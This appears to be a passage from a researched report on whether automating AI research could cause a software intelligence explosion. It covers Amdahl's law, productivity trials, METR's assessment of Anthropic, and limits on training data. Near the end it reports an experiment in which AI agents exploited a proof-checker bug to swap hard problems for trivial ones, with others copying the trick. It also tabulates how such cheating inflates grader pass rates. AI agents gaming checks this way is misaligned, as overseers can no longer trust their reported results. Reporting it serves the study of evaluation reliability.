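The time needed to train each new model would separately delay progress even if experiments were unlimited. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from an estimate that software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Shortening training runs to keep up with that faster pace takes a sixth doubling, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

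This matters more when an explosion needs fewer doublings. If the pace of progress would otherwise have doubled after one doubling of software, it now doubles after two. At the median values of Forethought's later simulation, the pace doubles only after about twenty doublings of software, so one more makes little difference.

The delay is much longer if AI takes over the research suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought's toy model gives the number of months until progress becomes infinite:

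| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, but doesn't prevent it. With training runs of about three months at the start, Forethought considers an explosion in under 10 months unlikely. The model leaves out improvements that don't require retraining, such as AI needing less computing power to run, and large improvements of this kind could make the explosion faster. But the delay could be much longer if developers can't split training across enough chips to finish it quickly. Training and experiments also use the same chips, so retraining more often would leave less computing power for research.

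### Records that could reveal σ

Doubling the amount of thinking has almost the same effect at every plausible σ, so records can help estimate σ only if they cover much larger changes. Cunningham and colleagues propose a survey asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or twice as much of both. Companies could use the answers to estimate the weights and the parallelisation penalty, but not σ. A hundredfold increase in thinking would make progress 10 times as fast at σ = 1, 6 times at 0.83 and 2.7 times at 0.61, but no manager has experienced such an increase.

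Companies may already have made changes of that size in how they allocate computing power. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. When thinking gets cheaper, a company that minimises costs spends a larger share of its budget on thinking if σ is above 1, and a smaller share if σ is below 1. The growth at OpenAI might therefore mean that thinking is replacing other inputs, but AI also became able to do work it couldn't do before, and the share may have started close to zero. To estimate σ, outsiders would need monthly spending on staff, experiments and AI agents, and the price of each.

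Experiment logs would help decide which of Whitfill and Wu's versions is closer to the truth. They would show whether tests grew along with the models and how often results from small tests held up in large ones. They could also show how many of the improvements that companies eventually adopted had looked useless at first. If many had, AI researchers with small experiment budgets would miss such improvements too.

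Laboratories with few chips are another source of evidence. Josephson reports that DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta used about 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1. If laboratories with few chips improved their algorithms about as quickly per researcher as those with many, that would suggest a high σ. But DeepSeek's most important improvements were scale-dependent, and a laboratory with few chips can borrow ideas that others tested with more chips. Records of where a laboratory's ideas came from would therefore matter as much as the amount of computing power it had.

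Even complete records would make it hard to separate the effect of staff from the effect of chips, because companies choose the two together. This is one reason *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* calls for deliberate tests instead.

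## How much do the tasks AI cannot yet do hold back research?

Even with plenty of chips, research could stay slow if people still had to do part of it. Many sceptics expect that part to limit the overall speed of research, however fast AI becomes at everything else. A small share of human work can cancel most of the gain from automation, but only while people still have to do that work.

### Amdahl's law and weak links

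Suppose a research project takes people 100 working days, and AI can take over 90 of them. If AI works ten times as fast as people, its part shrinks to 9 days and the project takes 19, so it goes 5.3 times as fast. If AI works a hundred times as fast, the project takes 10.9 days, a 9.2-fold speed-up. It can never take less than 10 days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold. This is Amdahl's law:

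speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/g)

Here s is the share of the original work that AI can't speed up, and g is how many times faster AI does the rest.

In the 19-day version, the slow tenth of the work takes up more than half the time. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort and become important bottlenecks.

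Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the slow tasks in fixed proportions. Economists usually allow some flexibility. If planning experiments is slow and running them is fast, for example, a team can plan less carefully and run more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this flexibility, though here it applies to different research tasks and not to thinking and computing power. If AI does its share of the tasks at unlimited speed, the largest possible speed-up is:

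(1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

When σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. When σ is between 0 and 1, the scarce tasks, or weak links, still impose a cap, but a much higher one.

| Share of the work that only people can do | Cap at σ = 0 (Amdahl's law) | Cap at σ = 0.5 | Cap at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 25% | 4 | 16 | 35 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 370 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 130,000 |

The last column uses Tadepalli's central value for σ, though nobody knows whether it fits AI companies.

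Amdahl's cap rises as AI learns more tasks. If AI learned half of the remaining human tasks every year, the cap would double every year, and the tasks still left to humans would slow research without stopping it. Tadepalli's capability condition concerns whether the cap rises fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of research.

Under Amdahl's law, automating the first 50% of the work can at most double the speed of research. Going from 90% to 95% doubles the maximum speed-up, from 10 times to 20 times. A company could therefore automate most of its research and see only a modest speed-up, and then its research could speed up a great deal as AI learned the last few tasks.

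The cap on the speedup is permanent only if there is an essential research task that AI never learns to do. Even then, the cap might be too high to matter much. In the simplified version of Forethought's simulation, ten years of AI progress happen in one year if software progress speeds up 20-fold. Amdahl's law permits a 20-fold speedup once people do less than a twentieth of the work, provided that neither crowding nor a shortage of experiments limits it.

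### What OpenAI's agents can do

OpenAI's staff give research tasks to coding agents, and OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether the agents succeed. It groups the tasks by how long they would probably take a person and leaves out those with no clear outcome. In November it published a follow-up, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), with figures up to October.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. The rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

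These success rates don't translate directly into time saved. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, while handing it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the person then has to do the whole task. At a success rate of 23%, the task takes 2.8 hours on average, so the agent barely helps. The average falls to 2.1 hours at 46% and 1.1 hours at 79%.

Suppose half of a researcher's work is monitoring, where AI succeeds 79% of the time, and half is writing code, where it succeeds 25% of the time. Monitoring becomes 2.7 times as fast and coding 1.1 times as fast, but the work as a whole becomes only 1.5 times as fast, because coding now takes up most of the time.

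The success rates also cover only the tasks that researchers choose to give to agents. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which can make their progress look slower than it is. But the figures leave out tasks that nobody would give to an agent, and these are the most likely weak links. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that agents produced. That share doesn't measure how much planning holds back research, because a decision that determines months of work may take only a few sentences.

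Figures on the use of agents are even harder to interpret. In August, OpenAI's research agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day on agents. These figures suggest that researchers find agents valuable, but eight hours spent by an agent on a failed approach still count as a full day's work.

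At least one weak link, troubleshooting technical problems in experiments, seems to be disappearing. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with these problems. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Colleagues told OpenAI's authors that agents are very good at this kind of troubleshooting.

Anthropic has a catalogue of 378 categories of research task, which can help find the weak links. Counting the categories that AI has mastered wouldn't give s, because one category may take up a tenth of researchers' time and another a few hours a year. To estimate s, Anthropic would need to know how much time its staff spent on each category before AI, and how much faster each has become.

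Chan and colleagues report that AI does 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision. If that work had made up the same share before AI, and AI did it instantly but helped with nothing else, Amdahl's law would limit the overall speed-up to a factor of 1.35. Any larger gain would have to come from tasks that people and AI do together, or from researchers doing less of the slow tasks.

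### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic covers the overall pace of progress, so it doesn't depend on a list of tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at the company between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free.

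METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR suggests this difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

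The result depends partly on models that Anthropic hasn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the released models alone could fit a single jump, with the same pace before and after. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration is less certain. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and outsiders can't see its reasons for attributing so much of the later progress to AI. METR also says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted has several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the question.

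The redactions also cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence that no bottleneck is already severely limiting research, but outsiders can't tell which bottlenecks METR examined or how closely.

Anthropic's own public statements had been more cautious. In its August risk report, it described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*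 (2026) also concludes that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Some outsiders had expected much less. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

Salvaggio objects that benchmarks favour problems whose answers a computer can check, which are also the problems developers train models to solve. Higher scores therefore don't show that AI is improving at the other skills research requires. This is a good objection to using the index to measure research ability. It matters less when judging whether Anthropic builds better models faster, because the index measures the models the research produces, regardless of who did the research.

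### Is choosing experiments a weak link?

People often name research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments, as the last human advantage. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested this skill with eight open-ended AI research tasks. Human experts and AI models designed the experiments and drew conclusions from them, but the same coding agent ran them all, to separate the choice of experiments from the skill needed to carry them out.

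Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 recruited experts. Models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend was steady, models caught up with the best human attempts around the middle of 2026.

This makes it much harder to argue that choosing experiments will remain a human task for long. It also makes the shortage of computing power less serious, because an AI that needs fewer experiments can do more research with the same chips. But somebody else chose the eight problems. Deciding which problem a company should work on for the next six months is a different skill, and it takes much longer to find out whether the decision was right.

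The study that Salvaggio describes, in which agents handled the engineering but persisted with failed approaches, seems to conflict with *TasteVal*. This may be partly because those agents had to carry out whole projects and recover from their own mistakes. Models may also have improved since. Researchers could investigate by giving the newest models the same unpublished questions and having people take over different parts of the work, such as choosing hypotheses or deciding when to give up. If human help with one part improved the results far more than help with the others, that part would be the bottleneck.

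### What the productivity trials found

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which experienced open-source developers listed tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, though the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster. The trial, which sceptics often cited as evidence that AI coding tools achieved little, is now out of date because the tools and the way developers use them have changed greatly.

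METR started a larger trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero.

METR considers these figures unreliable as a measure of AI's effect and thinks they are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed left out some tasks for the same reason. One developer said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who did other work while an agent was running also found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

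A trial like this is least reliable when AI helps most, because the people and tasks with the most to gain are the first to drop out. It is therefore weak evidence about the AI companies, where staff have better models and use them all day. The trials still show that people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower.

### Why self-reported speed-ups mislead

In a survey of technical workers (METR, 2026), the median respondent said AI tools had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR expected this gap, because AI changes which tasks people take on. For example, a researcher might use an AI agent to make a chart in one hour that would have taken twenty hours by hand. That is a 20-fold speed-up, but nobody would have made the chart without AI. If the chart is worth an hour and a half of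 ordinary work, the researcher's work in that hour was only 1.5 times as valuable as usual.

The respondents also estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025. METR was running its first trial at the time, and developers in it worked more slowly with AI than without it. The two groups were different, so both results could be right, but the trial's participants had been just as optimistic about AI's effect on their work.

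Self-reports at Anthropic are higher still. In a March 2026 survey, staff reported a median fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on this figure and raises the questions of what staff were asked and how long they spent answering. METR had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for having too small a sample, answer options that were too coarse and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

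The estimates below are for different groups and measure different things, so they don't form a trend.

| Estimate | What it measures | Speed-up or gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trial, early 2025 | Time per task, experienced developers | 0.84 |
| Trial from August 2025 | Time per task, returning developers | 1.22 |
| Trial from August 2025 | Time per task, new developers | 1.04 |
| Outside estimate, early 2026 | Research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.6 |
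| Survey, spring 2026 | Value of work, self-reported | 1.4–2 |
| Survey, spring 2026 | Speed of work, self-reported | 3 |
| Anthropic staff, March 2026 | Output, self-reported | 4 |
| Anthropic staff, autumn 2026 | Informal self-reports | 12 |

The outside estimate of 1.6 is from *My picture of the present in AI*, which put the figure at 1.4 at the start of the year. The estimate predates the announcement of Mythos, the Anthropic model that staff were rating when they reported fourfold gains, so part of the difference between 1.6 and 4 may be real. The informal reports of 12 come from Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

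### From faster coding to faster progress

Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) estimated how much more research this represents. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is 1, their output rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. For any σ between 0.5 and 2, the factor stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

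The growth in code is also evidence against the strictest version of Amdahl's law. If coding and everything else had to grow in step, even instant coding would only double the time researchers could spend on everything else, so they would have a use for only twice as much code. An eightfold increase suggests either that research tasks can partly replace each other or that much of the code isn't useful. Kwa thinks σ is probably at least 0.5 if researchers use their time well. A lower value would require AI to make coding more than 23 times as fast and researchers to spend less than 17% of their time on it.

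But AI may write more lines than a person would for the same job. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code per task. If Anthropic's code is 1.8 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. After also allowing for AI helping less on important code, research output rises only about twofold. Researchers may also write code because it has become easy and fun. A commenter on Kwa's note describes this problem at their own workplace, where colleagues now test product ideas more quickly but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa's best guess is that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

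When researchers become more productive, AI research speeds up by a smaller factor, because it also needs computing power. One formula that Kwa cites raises the labour speed-up to the power of 0.55. The 2.8-fold labour speed-up from eight times as much code would then make research 1.8 times as fast. If that gain applies only to algorithms, and algorithms account for half of AI progress, as Forethought assumes, AI as a whole would improve only 1.4 times as fast.

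Cotra works in the opposite direction, starting from METR's finding. For AI progress to double without faster growth in training compute, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because nobody knows exactly how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up has to be the square of that, or about 4 to 9. She raises this to about 10 because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's informal figure of 12 is close, but it is self-reported and therefore weak support.

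Cotra's estimate for the autumn is about four times Kwa's for the spring. They may differ partly because models improved in the meantime and Kwa counts only the gains from coding. But Cotra's estimate would be too high if AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or if progress became easier for other reasons, as Davidson suggests.

Under Amdahl's law, a tenfold labour speed-up requires AI to do at least 90% of the original work, even at unlimited speed. At σ = 0.61, it requires only about 60%. OpenAI's agents still often fail at tasks of a few hours, so 90% seems implausible for the autumn of 2026. If Cotra is right about the speed-up, research tasks can probably replace each other to a considerable degree, and the limit set by Amdahl's law is too strict.

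Even a doubled pace would last only if AI kept increasing its contribution or computing power grew faster. Cotra points out that ideas would become harder to find more rapidly than before, while the number of human researchers would grow at about the same rate.

### Data that would give the conversion

Records of how researchers spend their time would help most. If coding got much faster but still took the same share of their time, σ would be about 1. If that share fell sharply, σ would be lower. OpenAI's November post has a section on how researchers spend their time, and some proposed standard metrics also cover this. To estimate s, a company would also need its records from before AI, because the tasks still left to humans make up a larger share of today's work than they did of the original work.

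Project logs could show what each project was waiting for. If projects increasingly wait for a person to make a decision, human tasks are the bottleneck. If they wait for chips, automating more tasks won't help much. Companies could also measure research output by tracking how many improvements they adopt in finished models each month and how much each one contributes, which would be much better than counting lines of code.

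At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. Use of agents was growing at the time, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown significantly, so the record doesn't show how much the agents contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to compare periods with similar computing power.

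## Can AI find training data and reliable feedback above human level?

More chips and researchers can only improve AI if models have something to learn from. So far, people have supplied most of the training material by writing text, demonstrating skills and setting tests with known answers. AI that surpasses human experts can't learn much more from them, so it has to make its own training data and find a way to tell whether that data is good.

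Tom Davidson's September 2026 essay for Forethought distinguishes three kinds of shortage:

- A shortage of quantity means too little data of a kind developers already have, such as encyclopedia articles.
- A shortage of quality means that the data shows a skill at too low a level, as when developers have students' solutions to a maths problem but need an expert's.
- A shortage of coverage means that the data leaves a skill out, as when developers have finished financial models but no record of how anyone built them.

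The quality and coverage of training data will probably matter more than its quantity after AGI. People who talk about the data wall usually mean quantity, which is the easiest of the three to measure.

### When human text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of text worth training on, with a 90% interval from 100 to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 of an English word. The estimate allows for training on the same text several times. If trends continued, language models would use all of this text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

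When the text runs out depends on how much of it companies use to train each model. For a fixed amount of training compute, the best results come from about 20 tokens per parameter, and at that ratio the text would last until about 2028. But companies often train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. At five times that ratio the text would run out by 2027, and at a hundred times it would have run out in 2025. Patel and Han say leading models use up to a hundred times the 20-token ratio, so some companies may have run out already.

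Finding more text wouldn't delay a shortage for long. Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast* reported in 2024 that the data on the internet was growing by about 7% a year and the data used in AI training by 200%. At that rate, training data triples every year, so a tenfold larger supply would last only about two years longer. Developers could also make models larger without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing power before progress levels off. They thought progress beyond 2030 would need new methods, which they expected researchers to find.

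Leading researchers have disagreed about whether pretraining is nearing its limit. *Synthetic data powering pretraining* (2026) quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever saying in December 2024 that pretraining would end because "we have but one internet". Eleven months later, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, saw "no walls in sight". OpenAI's record so far fits Vinyals's view better. Cotra and Denain found that its pretraining loss began falling seven times as fast in 2026, when the text might already have been running out. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and code is one of the easiest kinds of data to generate and check.

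A shortage of text matters most if progress relies on scaling. In a software intelligence explosion, the fixed supply of chips would limit how much text a company could use anyway. Training takes computing power roughly equal to six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so with fixed computing power, a model trained on ten times as much text would have to be a tenth the size. Davidson adds that better software lets models reach the same ability with less computing power and less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. He therefore doesn't expect the quantity of data to be a problem.

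### When AI-made data helps

The simplest way to get more training data is to have each model write it for the next. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that repeating this naively makes progress level off and can then make models worse. One reason is that rare knowledge gets lost. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions some fact, and a model writes 10,000 documents for its successor. Even if the model imitates its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that none of the new documents mention the fact. If none do, later models can't recover the fact from each other's output.

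AI-made data is better for training when it contains something the model couldn't have produced on its first attempt. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, is the standard example. Its neural network suggested moves, and a search through possible continuations found better ones. DeepMind then trained the network to suggest the better moves immediately, which improved the next search. Genewein and colleagues think language models could improve similarly, by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training their successors to give the improved answer quickly.

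A reliable checker can also yield training data far better than the model's usual output. If a model solves a hard problem once in 50 attempts, a perfect checker can discard the 49 failures and keep the correct answer. But if the checker also passes one wrong answer in 50, about half of the answers it keeps will be wrong. The checker therefore has to be more accurate on problems the model rarely solves.

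AI can also make training data by rewriting human text. According to Datology AI's *BeyondWeb*, models trained on rephrased web documents did substantially better than models trained on the leading public datasets. Datology sells data curation, so it has an interest in this result, though it also stresses that good synthetic data is hard to make. *Generating persistent, editable 3D worlds* describes a 321-million-parameter model that matched or beat others of its size after training on fewer than 200 billion tokens of synthetic text based on Wikipedia.

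Rewriting makes better use of existing knowledge, but these results don't show that rewriting can take AI much beyond its sources. Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's output, has a similar limitation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's ability with 3% of the training compute, but only after someone had trained the larger model.

### How much software progress was better data

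Forecasts of a software explosion extrapolate from past efficiency gains. If many of those gains came from finding and selecting the best human data, they may not continue once AI surpasses the people who produced that data.

Patel and Han measured the 12-fold gain from better data and the 3.7-fold gain from better models with an unusually direct test. They took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models using combinations of the two. The oldest collection had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest draws on far more of the web and contains text that a classifier selected as likely to improve a model. Patel and Han then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

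Measured logarithmically, data accounts for about two-thirds of the two gains, but the split is not clear-cut because the gains must overlap considerably. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 44-fold improvement in efficiency. When Patel and Han changed both the design and the text, efficiency improved only about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57 times a year.

Better data may also matter less in large models. A small model can't absorb much, so it benefits a lot from carefully selected data, while a large one may learn more from a bigger and messier collection. Many improvements in model design made large training runs possible, a benefit that a small test can't measure. The experiment also left out reinforcement learning and data written by paid experts.

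In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion from experience. He counts few recent algorithmic improvements that had a massive effect. The main one is reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, and even that depends on good datasets. Anson Ho of Epoch AI finds much of this persuasive but isn't sure data accounts for that much of the progress, because studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very rapid progress. But he thinks better data is the best explanation for why AI improved a lot in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute.

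Suppose better data produced two-thirds of past software gains, and data improves half as fast once AI surpasses human experts. Software would then improve at two-thirds of its former pace. If that slower pace persisted while research effort grew as before, r would also fall by a third. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of r for language models would fall from 1.89 to about 1.26, and Forethought's median estimate would fall from 1.2 to 0.8, which is below the threshold for an explosion. If the slowdown were instead a one-time setback, r would stay the same.

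The easiest gains may also be gone before AI takes over the research. A reader of Epoch AI's article points out that by then companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments, which are simulated tasks that score an AI's performance. The reader expects diminishing returns from this spending, which is a main reason they doubt a software explosion.

### Is the handicap equal at every stage?

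Davidson thinks the slowdown would be a single setback. He defines a "human-quality ceiling" as the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or existing human work. Below the ceiling, they can filter out poor text or pay specialists to demonstrate their work. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers to build financial models. To go beyond the ceiling, AI has to create better examples than any it has seen, perhaps by thinking about each one for much longer. He thinks this is possible because difficult problems are often easier to set and check than to solve, but he expects it to be slower.

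He calls another source of delay the "paradigm tax". AI may first match human researchers by learning from a huge amount of human writing about today's methods. When it invents a new method, there will be no textbooks, tutorials or code for it to learn from. A few papers by the AI won't replace them, because today's language models need far more examples than people do. AI could therefore be as good as people at using existing methods but worse than them at using the ones it invents. It could avoid new methods, but that would slow research too.

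Davidson thinks that a lack of training data or reliable feedback wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because each problem makes every step harder by about the same factor. He imagines an intelligence explosion in which AI takes four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one more month to reach superintelligence. A bottleneck might lengthen these phases to six months and a month and a half, but the second would still take a quarter as long as the first. In the growth equation, the bottleneck would lower δ and leave r unchanged.

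This argument is convincing about the loss of human data, which happens only once, but less so about replacing that data, which might get harder with each step. People can help AI that is just above their own level by designing tasks they can check but not solve. This help becomes less useful as AI gets further ahead. New methods also build on one another. The first that AI invents may be a variation on something well documented, while the fifth may depend on four others that no person has ever written about.

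The faster progress would otherwise accelerate, the more the handicap could grow without ending the acceleration. In Davidson's example, it would have to grow from 1.5 to 6 before the later phase took as long as the earlier one. At the median values of Forethought's simulation, the handicap could grow by only about 3% per doubling of software efficiency before the acceleration ended. If r is 1.3 and λ is 0.6, the limit is about 10% per doubling.

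The handicap could also shrink. AI that learned from as few examples as people do would no longer face the paradigm tax. Until then, it could write the missing textbooks and have thousands of copies practise with each new method. In a footnote, Davidson describes a version of his model in which the ceiling raises r. If data has already been getting harder to improve as it approaches expert level, past trends include that slowdown, which might end once AI passes the ceiling. He thinks a sudden change at the ceiling is more likely.

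An equal handicap is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured it, and at Forethought's median values the guess would have to be almost exactly right. The best evidence for a small effect is that training data in many areas is already close to expert level. If progress in those areas hasn't slowed, as Davidson considers plausible, going beyond human level may not slow it much.

### The Goodhart Singularity

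AI that becomes superhuman at AI research might still be poor at other work. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to general superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed expects AI improving itself inside a data centre to get better at its own tests but not much better at the work they are supposed to represent.

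Reed argues that AI becomes good at what it gets to practise, and that companies lack the data to let it practise most real work. Code is an exception, because the text programmers write is the work itself. For negotiating or managing a company, models mostly have descriptions and advice. He compares this to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Learning more from each example wouldn't help with tasks that have no examples.

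He also doubts that simulations could fill the gap. A simulated market, for instance, would have to include what customers want, but nobody knows that until real customers choose. Even in software, he notes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of real programming problems.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a result that fits Reed's view that AI improves where it practises. An index based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although other measures did. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on these conditions. But this is only one index, and there could be other explanations.

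Davidson agrees that trained models generalise poorly, but argues that learning algorithms generalise well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, yet the AlphaZero algorithm can learn both. The transformer was designed for language but also works for images and sound. Human learning evolved among hunters but also works for abstract mathematics. AI companies could develop learning methods on some digital tasks, test them on very different ones, and keep those that transfer. He thinks that with a method as efficient as human learning, companies could collect enough data quickly. A thousand people in each job could record over 300 years of experience in four months.

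His examples support only part of this. AlphaZero worked on several games with exact rules and clear results, and image models learned from huge numbers of images. Both show that an algorithm can work in many fields, but not that it can work with little data or without a clear score. People can learn under those conditions, but evolution had millions of years of real-world feedback to make that possible. Reed therefore asks how AI in a data centre could recognise a good general learning method without a varied set of real problems to try it on.

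Reed's argument is strongest for work whose success depends on how people react, and weaker for engineering and science that AI can test on a computer. It gives more reason to expect a delay between superhuman AI research and ASI than a limit on AI research itself, although Reed told Transformer that missing data would slow the research too.

Davidson and Reed also disagree about how long it would take to collect the data. Davidson acknowledges that many companies will refuse to share their data because it gives them an advantage over competitors. But he expects AI developers to offer a high price or exclusive use of a model in return. He guesses that AI would learn most work in competitive industries within a year of a software explosion.

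Reed expects delays to add up to several years. He thinks the first months of recordings wouldn't be enough even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, also told Transformer that a shortage of experts limits how quickly it can build these environments. Some sceptics expect the delay to last 20 years or more, but few of these arguments imply a permanent stop.

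### When the tests stop working

AI that makes its own data needs reliable feedback, and its developers need to know whether it is still improving. Most current tests won't serve for long. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found that 29 could no longer distinguish well between the best models. They calculated an index from the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the statistical error of the difference, SE:

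saturation = exp(−((s₁ − s₅)/SE)²)

An index near 1 means the difference between the models could easily be chance, and the 29 benchmarks scored at least 0.7. This count depends heavily on how the study estimated the error. To keep large tests from dominating, the study treated a test with 2,500 questions as if it had only 50. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the index is 0.88, but it would be 0.002 if all 2,500 questions were counted. The ranking of benchmarks changes little between the two methods, but only 18% of the benchmarks stay in the same one of the five categories. The study is therefore better evidence on which tests last than on how many can no longer distinguish the top models.

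Larger benchmarks took longer to saturate, and those written by experts probably did too. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks were private. Saturation may simply mean that AI has mastered a task and developers need a harder test. But far above human level, people can no longer provide the answers or judge them quickly.

Genewein and colleagues suggest several ways around this, such as having AI systems compete or set each other problems. A competition can show which of two systems is stronger at a game, but not how much that strength helps elsewhere. Progress on open scientific problems would be a more general test, but feedback would be slow and noisy. Pachocki wants companies to adopt prediction of unseen text as a shared measure. It needs no human grader and has no ceiling at human level. Lorica points out that it has also remained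 useful while many benchmarks became obsolete. However, it misses much of what models gain from reinforcement learning.

Optimisation can also make a test misleading by exploiting its faults. People design graders for the behaviour they expect, but a capable AI may find behaviour they didn't think of. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents tried to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. When the agents struggled, one found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating.

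Genewein and colleagues doubt that such incidents are isolated, because testing general ability requires complicated software that can contain many faults. The table shows how hypothetical rates of cheating would affect an automatic grader's results, assuming that every cheat fools the grader and that honest attempts succeed in 30% or 5% of all runs.

| Runs with cheating | Share of passes that are fake, 30% honest successes | Share of passes that are fake, 5% honest successes |
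|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 14% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 80% |
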